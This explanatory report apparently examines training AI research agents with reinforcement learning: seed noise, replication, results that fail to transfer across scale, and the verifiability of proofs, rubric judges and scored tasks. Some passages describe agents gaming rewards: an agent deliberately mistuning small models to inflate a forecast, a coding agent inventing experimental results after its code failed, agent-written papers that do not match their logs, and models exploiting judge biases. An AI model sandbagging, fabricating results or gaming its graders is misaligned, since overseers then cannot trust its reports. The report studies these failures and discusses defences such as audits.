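With a **held-out test**, the agent chooses its best result on one set of data and is rewarded for how that result scores on another. This removes the luck of an easy set of questions and requires only one more evaluation, though halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions. It does not remove the luck of a good training seed, because a model from a lucky run is better on both sets, even if the method that produced it is not. That luck hardly matters to a company that only wants a good model. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that a few attempts are enough to identify a good piece of work by a coding agent, while ranking agent configurations takes tens of runs.

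**Fixed seeds** make comparisons more precise with almost no extra compute. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining*, the baseline varied by 0.5 points across seeds, but the gain over a baseline with the same seed varied by only 0.2. However, if every episode uses the same seed, an agent can learn tricks that work only with that seed, and averaging over episodes no longer cancels out the seed's effect. During RL, it is safer for the grader to draw a new seed for each episode that the agent cannot choose.

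**Forced replication** is the most direct way to guard against results that win by chance. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), the software around a research agent first measures the noise between seeds, then reruns the agent's best result with new seeds and reports the average. A result counts only if it beats the baseline by at least twice the noise. Rerunning the winner of 20 experiments and the baseline five times each adds 50% to the compute used, while running all 20 candidates 16 times would multiply it by 16. The five reruns reliably confirm only improvements of about 1.8σ or more.

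Rerunning training with new seeds can also miss part of the noise. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) attributes at most 10% of the variance in its RL results to the training seed. Most of the rest was either due to the batch of attempts used as training data or unexplained.

Repeating an experiment uses runs that could test new ideas, so researchers need skill in judging when a repeat is worthwhile. The strongest human experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's study measured the spread between runs in their first experiment, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely reran anything with a new seed. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) describes a policy trained to divide a fixed number of noisy measurements between new candidates and re-tests. It beat random ordering but not the best hand-written rule, so a simple rule may be enough for this decision.

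Reducing σ can take less compute than adding runs, since cutting σ to a third cuts the number of runs needed to a ninth. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that with 32 answers to each AIME question, the standard deviation between repeated evaluations was only 0.7 to 1.2 points. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) averaged scores over several checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), which requires no extra training. They also found that benchmarks with noisy scores between checkpoints tend to be noisy between seeds. This helps a team choose a less noisy benchmark, but Verma warns against using the variation between checkpoints as σ in the sample-size formula.

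### Coding is noisy too

Coding agents seem to be a counterexample to the claim that noise holds back training. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) warns that improvements of about 3 points on tests such as SWE-bench Verified often fall within the variation between runs, yet RL has worked well on such tasks.

Much of the variation in coding test results, however, comes from the model writing different programs on different attempts. RL needs this variation because it learns by comparing attempts. The same program usually gets the same result every time it is tested, whereas in research the same program can get a different score each time it runs.

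Unit tests make mistakes, but RL can work despite many of them. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), models trained on weak tests did not produce a growing share of wrong programs, although nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs. The tests still passed correct programs more often than wrong ones, so $J$ was positive.

The coding evidence therefore shows that imperfect rewards can train a good agent when there are enough episodes. Guo and colleagues used about 5.3 million attempts, whereas the earlier worked example with 40-hour experiments has only 64,000 episodes. If σ were three times τ, those 64,000 episodes would be equivalent to about 6,400 clean ones.

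Averaging over episodes lets an agent learn despite noise if the errors are independent between episodes, the agent cannot choose which noisy result is counted, and the true differences between attempts are not tiny compared with the noise. The differences are large enough on Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, which have deliberately clean scores. Judging by their repeated runs, noise would add little to the number of episodes needed. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments on Terminal-Bench, the differences between candidates were so small that comparing them with one trial per task was no better than a coin flip. As an agent improves, it may move from the first situation towards the second, because its attempts become more alike in quality while the noise in each experiment stays the same.

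## Results that change with scale

Researchers test most ideas on models much smaller than the ones they hope to improve. A result transfers across scale if it still holds for the larger model. A method that improves a small model may not help a large one, or may make it worse. Repeating the small experiment does not reveal this, because every repeat tests the method only at the small scale.

### Three failures of transfer

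The gain from a new method sometimes shrinks as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. It tested ten alternatives against AdamW, the standard optimizer. A speed-up of 1.4 means that AdamW needs 1.4 times as much training data to reach the same loss. The best speed-ups fell from about 1.4 for a model with 130 million parameters to 1.1 for one with 1.2 billion. At the larger size, the speed-up no longer improved the average benchmark score, which was 66.98 for Muon, one of the alternatives, and 67.15 for AdamW.

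In other cases the ranking flips. Muon was the best optimizer when training used up to 80 tokens per parameter, but Soap and Kron overtook it at 160. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) gives an example close to the Zulu problem, in which the model has to read the same text several times. The best number of repetitions was 16 for a model with 50 million parameters. The trend from a smaller size pointed to 24 for a model with 80 million, but the best number was 8. At 520 million parameters, 8 repetitions also beat 16 in all twelve paired runs.

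Some methods help only above a certain model size. Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict several upcoming tokens at once. *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024) tested it on code at six sizes from 300 million to 13 billion parameters, and found that it made the small models worse and the large ones better. *KORMo* (2025), a project to build a Korean language model, also found that ordinary next-token prediction worked better at about a billion parameters. *Over-Tokenized Transformer* (2025) reports that a method that predicts tokens in groups of three also made small models worse and large ones better.

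Researchers eventually notice when a method that did well on a small model disappoints on a larger one, because somebody tries it. They may never discover that a method that did poorly on a small model would have done well on a larger one, since few teams pay for a large run after a poor small-scale result.

The biggest gains in the field's recent history may have grown with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy target loss and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The ratio was about 77 at 2017 compute budgets and 352 when extrapolated to 2023 budgets. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers and a better division of compute between model size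 and data account for 88% of the efficiency gains the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. The smaller improvements they tested raised efficiency less than tenfold in total.

The 2023 figure is a very long extrapolation, because the models it was based on had at most 29 million parameters. It also conflicts with *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted historical data and found that changes in how steeply loss falls with scale had contributed very little to algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large scale, but suggests this may be because companies were scaling up compute and so developed methods that suited it. With fixed compute, they might have found different methods.

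### Predicting across scale

The main tool for predicting a large run is a scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of smaller runs. A common form is

$$L(N, D) = \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}} + c$$

where $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The first two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. The constant $c$ is the irreducible loss, which would remain however large both became.

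Researchers usually fit a scaling law to models of increasing size and hold out a larger model to check the prediction. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them at up to 268 million. The laws held, but only after a thorough search over hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training. With 4 configurations per size, no law was visible; with 64, it was visible but imprecise; and with 256, it was accurate. Small models need more tuning because fewer settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

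Training 256 configurations of a frontier model is too expensive, so researchers also need a rule for adapting hyperparameters from small models to larger ones. The most important hyperparameter is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. In a wider network, each unit adds up more inputs, so the same learning rate changes its output by more. Maximal update parameterization, or μP, adjusts the learning rate so that one update changes each layer's output by about the same amount at any width. When the width grows eightfold, the learning rate in the hidden layers must fall to an eighth for Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based, but stays the same for Muon. A comparison that scales both optimizers' settings in the same way therefore puts one of them at a disadvantage.

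These tools work less well for predicting the effects of changing the training data. Lourie and colleagues rely on the finding that models with equal loss have equal abilities, which holds only if the training data stays the same. They conclude that small experiments still have limited power to predict how changing the data will affect a large model. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) gives more reason for optimism. It found that small changes to the hyperparameters could reverse which data looked better, because each data recipe has its own best settings. But a protocol designed to predict each recipe's tuned performance gave results that agreed closely with large tuned runs across 23 recipes.

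### Two loss curves that cross

Wen, Hall and colleagues fitted a scaling law to each of two optimizers, using runs of up to 1.2 billion parameters:

$$L_{\text{AdamW}} = \frac{21.43}{N^{0.1555}} + \frac{276.4}{D^{0.2804}} + 1.7324$$

$$L_{\text{Muon}} = \frac{32.75}{N^{0.1864}} + \frac{59.02}{D^{0.2074}} + 1.8063$$

The table works out both formulas at 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio.

| Parameters | AdamW loss | Muon loss | Better optimizer |
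|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 3.539 | 3.471 | Muon, by 0.068 |
| 1.2 billion | 2.902 | 2.886 | Muon, by 0.016 |
| 7 billion | 2.571 | 2.573 | AdamW, by 0.002 |
| 70 billion | 2.282 | 2.297 | AdamW, by 0.014 |

The curves cross at about 5 billion parameters. A team that compared the optimizers at 130 million parameters would find Muon clearly better and choose it. If the formulas are right, its 70-billion-parameter model would then be slightly worse than one trained with the other optimizer.

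The formulas may well be wrong, because their typical errors on the runs used to fit them were 0.003 for AdamW and 0.005 for Muon, both larger than the predicted gap at 7 billion parameters. Moving Muon's curve up or down by 0.005 shifts the crossing to about 3 or 10 billion. At very large sizes the comparison depends mostly on the irreducible loss, which is 0.074 higher in Muon's formula. Lourie and colleagues found that this constant varied widely when they refitted a law to different samples of runs. They trust a scaling law near the data it was fitted to and warn against choosing a method by its extrapolated final loss.

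The gain may also shrink because the settings were scaled poorly. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, kept Muon's speed-up near 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They set the learning rate by μP and reduced weight decay (a steady shrinking of the parameters during training) in inverse proportion to width. When they instead scaled both the learning rate and weight decay this way, which suits AdamW, the speed-up at 1.4 billion fell below 1.1. Wen, Hall and colleagues had chosen their settings for 1.2 billion parameters with a fitted rule, which they checked with a full search only for AdamW. Before either study appeared, the Chinese company Moonshot had used a variant of Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. Muon can therefore work at very large scale,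 although that run alone does not show that it beats AdamW there.

Small differences in loss matter because they correspond to large differences in compute. Qiu and colleagues note that loss may fall only as the 0.05 power of compute, in which case a 2% change in loss corresponds to a change of about 40% in compute.

### What a small-scale reward teaches

An agent rewarded for its results on small models learns what works on small models. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) trains an agent to edit the training code of a language model small enough for one GPU, with a reward that depends on that model's score on held-out text. Si and colleagues' agent is also rewarded for small-scale results, from training runs that last 25 minutes.

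Training on more episodes does not solve this problem. Independent errors average out over many episodes, but an error due to scale favours the same methods every time, so further training strengthens the agent's preference for them. Multi-token prediction, for example, would earn a low reward in every small experiment, and the agent would learn to stop proposing it.

Stopping experiments early adds a similar bias. *AutoResearch-RL* reports up to 2.4 times better sample efficiency from aborting unpromising runs. But Wen, Hall and colleagues found that the ranking of optimizers can change late in training, when the learning rate falls, because some improve quickly at first and then level off. An agent trained only on the results of early stopping would learn to prefer optimizers that improve quickly, even when slower ones would finish ahead.

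A reward based on frontier training runs would avoid these biases, but a company trains a new frontier model at most a few times a year. Each run also combines many changes, so the final result does little to show which of them helped.

### Rewarding the trend or the forecast

One response is to reward the trend across model sizes instead of the result from a small model. The grader would use each proposed method to train models of several sizes, fit a scaling law to their losses and reward the agent according to the predicted loss at a larger size. Multi-token prediction could then earn a reward for improving with size, if the tested models were large enough to show the improvement.

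Small pre-training experiments take a manageable amount of compute. According to Lourie and colleagues' figures, 256 runs at each of their four smallest model sizes take about a third as much computation as one run of a billion-parameter model. But their law was accurate only about one order of magnitude beyond the data used to fit it. A reward based on it would train the agent to find what works at a few hundred million parameters, which is still far from the size of frontier models.

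RL experiments need much more. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to a model's pass rate $R$ as training compute $C$ grows:

$$R_C - R_0 = \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the starting pass rate, $A$ the ceiling the method approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ the compute at which it has made half its total gain, and $B$ the steepness of the rise. A method with a low $C_{\text{mid}}$ and a low ceiling leads at first but falls behind as compute increases. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the rest of a 100,000-hour run. The whole study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours.

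Khatri and colleagues usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits because early results made the curves unstable. They ran most first tests of a design choice for 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. If each of the 64,000 episodes in the earlier worked example included one 4,000-GPU-hour test, the tests would use 256 million GPU-hours in total.

An agent could also game a reward based on the trend across model sizes. Suppose a method has a loss of 4.0 at 10 million parameters and 3.6 at 100 million, and the grader extends a straight line on logarithmic axes to a billion. The forecast is 3.6 × 3.6/4.0, or 3.24. If the agent deliberately tunes the smaller model badly, raising its loss to 4.1, the line becomes steeper and the forecast improves to 3.16. To prevent this, the grader would have to tune the models itself or base the reward on a larger run that the agent cannot influence.

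A reward for forecasting the large run correctly is harder to game in this way, because a spoiled small run makes the forecast worse. Existing benchmarks already include related tasks. *SLDBench v2* (2026) scores agents on discovering scaling laws, and one of the seven tasks in *RE-Bench*, by Wijk, Lin and colleagues, is a scaling-law experiment. A company could score many forecasts against its archive of finished runs without training anything new.

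Such an archive would need pairs of small and large runs of the same method, including methods that failed. Companies rarely do large runs of methods that did badly in small tests, so the archive would contain little evidence about effects that appear only at scale. It would also need to cover enough different methods that the agent could not just memorize which ones won. Training on the archive would teach the agent to judge methods, which would help it choose between its ideas but would not by itself teach it to think of better ones.

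### Innovations that do transfer

Many valuable methods were developed at small scale and still worked at large scale. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half could have been developed with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or with hardware no more powerful than eight H100s. Nine of the 36 needed almost no compute. Some of these are faster ways to do the same mathematical operations, so they cannot change what a model learns at any size.

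The Transformer is also on the list. Its inventors used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a machine with eight GPUs. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that small experiments greatly understated its advantage over the LSTM but still showed one, so a reward based on such experiments would have favoured the Transformer.

Some improvements that research agents find on small models also work on larger ones. Fortune (2026) describes a two-day trial in which an agent set up by the researcher Andrej Karpathy ran 700 experiments on a small language model and found 20 improvements. Together, they sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%.

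Barnett's list, however, contains only methods that developers adopted, so it doesn't show how many methods that worked at small scale failed later. He also counted only the compute used in the paper that introduced each innovation, and a later team often used more compute to confirm it at scale. Among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, the amount used grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

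Human researchers face the same limit and make the same mistakes. An influential 2020 scaling law led developers to increase model size much faster than training data, and in 2022 another team found that the two should grow at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the error partly to the small size of the earlier experiments, and estimate that correcting it was equivalent to having 3.7 times as much compute at 2023 budgets.

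Researchers also took nearly three years to settle where to put a Transformer's normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range. Placing them before each block helped most clearly in deep, expensive models, and a mathematical analysis of the start of training resolved the question. Lourie and colleagues later reached the same answer with about as much compute as five runs of a billion-parameter model. They found that models with the layers before each block were easier to tune and scaled better over the sizes they tested. Only their forecast for larger sizes depended on assuming that both designs have the same irreducible loss.

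The failure of small-scale results to hold at larger scale is therefore mainly a bottleneck for research, but it becomes a bottleneck for training agents when an agent's only reward is its score on small models. Human researchers check such scores against theory and against what happened when earlier methods were scaled up. An agent rewarded only for the scores has no incentive to make these checks.

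## Verifiability: what can be checked automatically in code, mathematics and research

A computer can score a small model automatically, although the score may mislead. Many of the claims that researchers make cannot be scored this way. For example, no test suite can check whether a filter improved a model's Zulu because it removed menu text, or whether Zulu was the right problem to work on.

### Four tests of a check

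A check used as a training reward should be automatic, so that nobody has to grade each attempt, and fast, because training needs thousands or millions of rewards. It should be hard to cheat, because RL strengthens any shortcut that earns a high score. It should also measure what people want, not something that tends to accompany it.

The table applies the tests to six claims. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. A GPU kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor.

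| Claim | Automatic? | Fast? | Hard to cheat? | Measures the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Lean proof is valid | Yes | Yes, unless the proof is huge | Yes, apart from bugs in Lean | Yes, if the formal statement is the intended one |
| A program passes its unit tests | Yes | Seconds | Fairly, but weak tests pass wrong programs | Partly, since tests cover only some cases |
| A GPU kernel runs faster | Yes | Seconds | Only if the grader also checks the output | Yes, on the hardware and inputs tested |
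| A model scores better on held-out data | Yes | Minutes to weeks, because training comes first | Fairly, if the agent cannot see the data or pick a lucky run | Partly, since small models are proxies for large ones |
| An explanation is correct | Rarely | No, it needs new experiments | No, a fluent wrong explanation can persuade | Only if the experiments rule out rival explanations |
| A problem was worth solving | No | No, it can take years | No | No agreed measure exists |

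A team can test an explanation indirectly. If the filter helped because it removed menu text, removing only that text should help about as much as the whole filter. But someone has to think of that experiment, and a rival explanation may predict the same result.

### Mathematics, where the check is exact

Mathematics and theoretical computer science do best on these tests, and in autumn 2026 AI systems solved some of the fields' most famous open problems. Lean has checked proofs of three of these results.

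In October, an internal Claude model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard type of logic puzzle, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the model found the core of a faster algorithm in 14 million output tokens with no human input.

In November, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The result means that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the input than an ordinary computer needs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) describes a research system that ran a non-public Anthropic model and completed the proof on the third day.

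Later that month, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The original hypothesis, from 1859, limits how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean code, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

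These proofs required new ideas, so AI can do creative work where checking is exact, even when the search is long. A long search is also less of a problem in mathematics than in machine learning. The system spent most of the three days reasoning, not waiting for experiments. Lean can also check each intermediate result separately, which gives exact partial credit, whereas three days of small training runs would give only noisy scores.

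The results fit premise 1 of the argument for a long delay, that recent gains come largely from RL with reliable reward. They do not prove it, because a company can use Lean to reward a model during training or only to sort correct proofs from incorrect ones afterwards. If Lean was used only for sorting, the model learned to write proofs without rewards from Lean, and models might learn research skills the same way.

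AI has also increased how much of mathematics a computer can check. FrenzyMath's *Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) describes a translation of the 2002–2003 proof into Lean, based on a book of more than 500 pages. Such translations used to be slow and laborious, but mathematicians and AI agents did most of this one in half a month. The same approach would help less with machine learning experiments, because somebody still has to do a training run to check a claim about it, however precisely the claim is stated.

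### What a proof checker leaves open

Aaronson points out that even Lean has had bugs in its core checking program that allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and he thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such flaws. But as of late November, no AI result with a Lean proof had needed to be retracted, while several without one had.

Somebody also has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider, 2026) does this for OpenAI's separate refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and finds that the Lean statement is correct but gives a weaker bound than the one in OpenAI's paper. It also calculates that the algorithm is no better than trying every possibility unless the puzzle has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The theorem therefore doesn't make any real puzzle easier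 to solve, although it answers a major theoretical question.

A Lean proof may also cover only part of a result. In December, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean checked one such space, while the accompanying papers assert that there are infinitely many. OpenAI gave two proofs, and only one of them has a Lean version so far, according to Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*

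A proof can be valid without anyone understanding it. Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that when OpenAI released 372 results in October, almost no human had yet understood any of the proofs.

A proof checker also doesn't show which theorems are worth proving. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed their conjecture more than 15 years before PSI proved it. They cared about it because they had shown that it would settle an older question about quantum speed-ups, as Aaronson explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). Lean could certify that the conjecture settles that question, but not that the question matters. Mathematicians had spent decades identifying the problems that AI solved in 2026, so the solutions are little evidence of whether AI can find such problems itself.

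An exact check can prove experts wrong. The time needed to multiply two large $n \times n$ matrices grows roughly as $n^\omega$, and in November OpenAI proved that $\omega$ is exactly 9/4. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson recalls often hearing colleagues say they were extremely confident that it was 2. A judge trained to agree with those colleagues would have penalized the right answer.

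### Rubric rewards for research plans

Where no exact check exists, developers can have a language model grade the work. They often give the grader a rubric, a list of criteria for that task, and use the share of criteria met as the reward. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way to write research plans, without running any experiments.

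They began with 6,872 published machine learning papers. For each paper, one language model extracted the problem the researchers had faced and listed 15 features that a good plan should have. Another model chose the best ten as the rubric. One paper was about rewriting the instructions that tell language models how to use software tools, and its rubric required the plan to include a way to decide when to stop rewriting.

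The model in training receives only the problem and writes a plan of up to 750 words. A frozen copy of the original model then grades the plan using the rubric. For each rubric item, it checks the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as being specific and avoiding needless cost, and counts the item as satisfied only if it finds no violation. A plan that satisfies seven of the ten items gets a reward of 0.7, or −0.3 if it exceeds the word limit. RL then compares eight plans for the same problem, using the procedure described earlier for mathematics.

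The rubric gives the grader an advantage over the writer. With it, a model may detect that a plan lacks a stopping rule even if it couldn't propose one itself.

Goel and colleagues had 25 experts compare plans that a model wrote for 100 problems before and after training. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons, and the average rating rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. The new plans were more thorough but more complicated, and experts judged them more feasible only 36% of the time. After a separate model was trained on medical papers, a jury of three frontier models scored its machine learning plans 15% higher, so some of the planning skill carried over between fields.

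Nobody carried out the plans, so it is unclear whether they would lead to better research. The rubrics also come from the approaches taken in the papers, so a better plan that takes a different approach could score badly. Goel and colleagues leave judgments of novelty and scientific value to the person who sets the problem, so the training does not reward the choice of problem.

### How well automated reviewers judge papers

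Other systems judge finished papers. The AI Scientist, developed at Sakana AI and several universities, proposes ideas, runs experiments, and writes and reviews its own papers. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares its automated reviewer with past decisions at a leading machine learning conference. The reviewer's balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on papers the conference accepted and on papers it rejected, was 69%, or 66% on papers too recent to be in its training data. Human reviewers scored 66% in an earlier experiment.

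The automated reviewer was much more lenient, however. It accepted 52% of the recent papers that the conference had rejected, while human reviewers accepted 17% of the papers that other reviewers had rejected. The averages match because humans also rejected many more of the good papers. For both, $J$, the share of good work that passes minus the share of bad work that passes, is about 0.31. If the errors were random, either kind of reviewer could train an agent, though slowly.

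Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers by The AI Scientist to a conference workshop. One received an average of 6.33 out of 10 from human reviewers, high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, so three typical submissions would have produced about two acceptances. The workshop also invited negative results, which the paper reported, and the team had picked the most promising outputs at each stage. The team judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

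A convincing paper can also report experiments that were never run. In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected 201 open-ended research tasks from conference workshops and had a coding agent run experiments for ten of them. In eight of the ten, the reported results came from made-up or placeholder data. The agent often invented results after its code failed, even when instructed not to.

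The language-model judges in that study disagreed with human experts about as much as the experts disagreed with each other. They caught more of the fabrication than the experts did, because they inspected the code and logs while the experts mostly read the paper. But they gave much higher scores to ideas, which they judged before any experiment was run, than to finished papers. OpenAI's o4-mini averaged 8.1 out of 10 for its ideas across all 201 tasks, and just under 4 for its finished papers on ten of those tasks.

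*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents on a benchmark called ResearchArena. Three coding agents, from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot, wrote 117 papers for about $9 each. An automated reviewer that read only the manuscripts gave the Anthropic agent's papers an average of 5.45, between the averages for rejected human papers (5.34) and accepted ones (5.59). When reviewers could also inspect the code and logs, the three agents' average scores fell by 0.42 to 0.86 points.

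Part of that fall may be due to using different reviewers, but Zhang and colleagues also inspected the papers themselves and found that the paper did not match the files behind it in 5% of the OpenAI agent's papers, 31% of the Anthropic agent's and 77% of the Moonshot agent's. They judged that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a leading conference. The manuscript-only reviewer would have accepted 76% of the human papers that the conference accepted and 52% of those it rejected, which gives a $J$ of only 0.24.

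Access to the code helps people too. *FactReview* (2026) describes a tool that checks a paper's claims by running its code. In a study of 36 papers, reviewers found 9.4 problems per paper with the tool and 5.6 without it, and using it cut their time by 74%. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* journals, and several credited the AI reviewers with finding problems in the code.

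### Why training against a judge makes it less reliable

Most of these accuracy figures come from papers that nobody had optimized to please an automated judge. Training does exactly that. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) breaks a judge's score $s$ into three parts:

$$s = q + b + \varepsilon$$

Here $q$ is the true quality of the work, $b$ is the effect of the judge's biases, such as favouring long answers, and $\varepsilon$ is random error. Random error averages out over many attempts, but bias, like an error due to scale, favours the same features every time, so the model learns to produce them.

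Early in training, attempts differ a lot in quality, and those with the highest scores are usually better. Once the model has made the easy improvements, its attempts differ less, and which ones score highest depends more on bias in the scoring. Quality can then fall. For example, if the scoring favors impressive but unnecessary detail, that detail can take space from something useful in a plan limited to 750 words.

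Goel and colleagues saw signs of this. The training grader's scores kept rising, but after about 120 steps they began to diverge from a stronger model's scores. Later plans contained more unnecessary detail, so the team used the version from step 100. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a clearer case, in which a separate measure of quality rose and then fell while the training judge's score kept rising. On one set of research questions, the separate measure ended 22 points below its peak.

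There are several partial remedies. *Rubric Dropout* omits randomly selected criteria at each step, so the model never trains twice against the same rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the training judge with a panel of three frontier models and counts a criterion as met only if all three mark it as met. This comparison exposes gains that appear only in the weaker judge's scores.

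A company training the world's best model has no stronger model to use as a judge, and Goel and colleagues suggest it would need human experts. Their experts had 45 minutes to compare each pair of plans. At that pace, one comparison for every two of the 64,000 episodes in the earlier example would take 24,000 hours, or about a year's work for a dozen people. A large company could afford that, but the model would then be training against the experts' biases.

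### Is judging research easier than doing it?

Judging a Lean proof is clearly easier than producing one, but whether judging research is easier than doing it depends on what the judge has to establish. People often answer doubts about judges by saying that judging work is easier than producing it. Where that is true, a model could improve by learning from its own judgments, as Goel and colleagues' model did for a while.

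Checking that a paper reports its results honestly is fairly easy. Zhang and colleagues note that there is a definite answer to whether a reported number matches the results file and whether a cited paper exists. They regard novelty as inherently subjective and left it out of their inspection.

Checking whether an improvement is real may require a replication that costs more than the original work. One of the RL experiments that Wang and colleagues logged costs about $1,000. An agent could spend about $2,000 to run a new method and a baseline once each and report an improvement of one standard deviation. By the earlier calculation, a reliable test of that claim takes 32 runs and costs about $33,000.

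Checking a result takes less effort relative to producing it if the agent had to search for the result. The forced replication described earlier takes half as many runs as a search through 20 methods, though it can reliably confirm only a large improvement. Checking a Lean proof usually takes a far smaller fraction of the effort needed to find it.

A judge could predict which idea will work instead of running a replication, but both the human experts and the trained model in Wen, Si and colleagues' comparison were often wrong. Such predictions also require much the same research taste that the training is supposed to produce.

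Random audits would make replication cheaper. A company could give zero reward to any paper whose numbers do not match its logs, replicate a random 5% of the rest, and make the penalty for a failed replication 20 times larger to offset the low chance of an audit. The $33,000 test would then cost an average of $1,650 per paper, though the rare, large penalties would make the rewards noisier. These audits would encourage careful experiments and honest reports, but they would not filter out careful, honestly reported work on pointless questions.

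## Training on the parts of machine learning research that can be scored

Developers don't need learned judges if they train agents only on research tasks that produce a numerical score. Prediction competitions, such as the 75 in MLE-bench, are the most common source. *AI Scientist via Synthetic Task Scaling* (Cai and Behl, 2026) describes another collection, MLGym, whose 13 tasks range from image recognition to simple games. The agent starts with a working program and has 50 rounds to improve its score. Other scored tasks include making a GPU kernel faster, training a small language model to a set loss as quickly as possible (a speed-run), raising a small model's benchmark score by further training, and reproducing a published result.

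| Task | Score | What the agent practises | What the task leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction competition | Accuracy on hidden data, or rank among human entrants | Preparing data, combining known methods, debugging | Inventing methods, deciding what is worth predicting |
| Kernel speed | Running time, if the output is correct | Finding bottlenecks, managing memory | Any question about what a model learns |
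| Training speed-run | Time or steps to a fixed loss | Optimizers, network design, telling gains from noise | Large models, any goal other than the fixed loss |
| Post-training a small model | Benchmark accuracy after a fixed training time | Choosing algorithms, data and settings | Whether the gain extends beyond the benchmark |
| Reproducing a paper's number | Agreement with the paper, or share of a rubric met | Reading, filling in missing details, implementation | The idea and the experimental design, which the paper supplies |

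In every row, someone else has chosen the problem and the measure of success, so an agent trained on these tasks gets no practice at noticing that a measure is misleading or that a question is not worth answering. The score for reproduction is also less reliable than the others, because an agent could print the published number without running anything. A grader therefore has to inspect the work behind the number. PaperBench, a collection of reproduction tasks, splits each paper into many small parts and grades them with a rubric, so it shares some of the problems of rubric rewards.

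### Making tasks in bulk

Existing task collections are too small for RL. A run of 64,000 episodes on MLE-bench would repeat each competition about 850 times, and the agent could memorize what works on each one. Developers therefore have language models write new tasks.

Cai and Behl's pipeline needs no human input. OpenAI's GPT-5 first lists 1,000 machine learning topics. For each topic, it writes a task description and proposes a dataset. The pipeline then searches Hugging Face, a public library of models and data, for the closest match, and discards any task that needs data but has no match. For the remaining tasks, GPT-5 writes the starter code, a baseline solution and the program that scores submissions.

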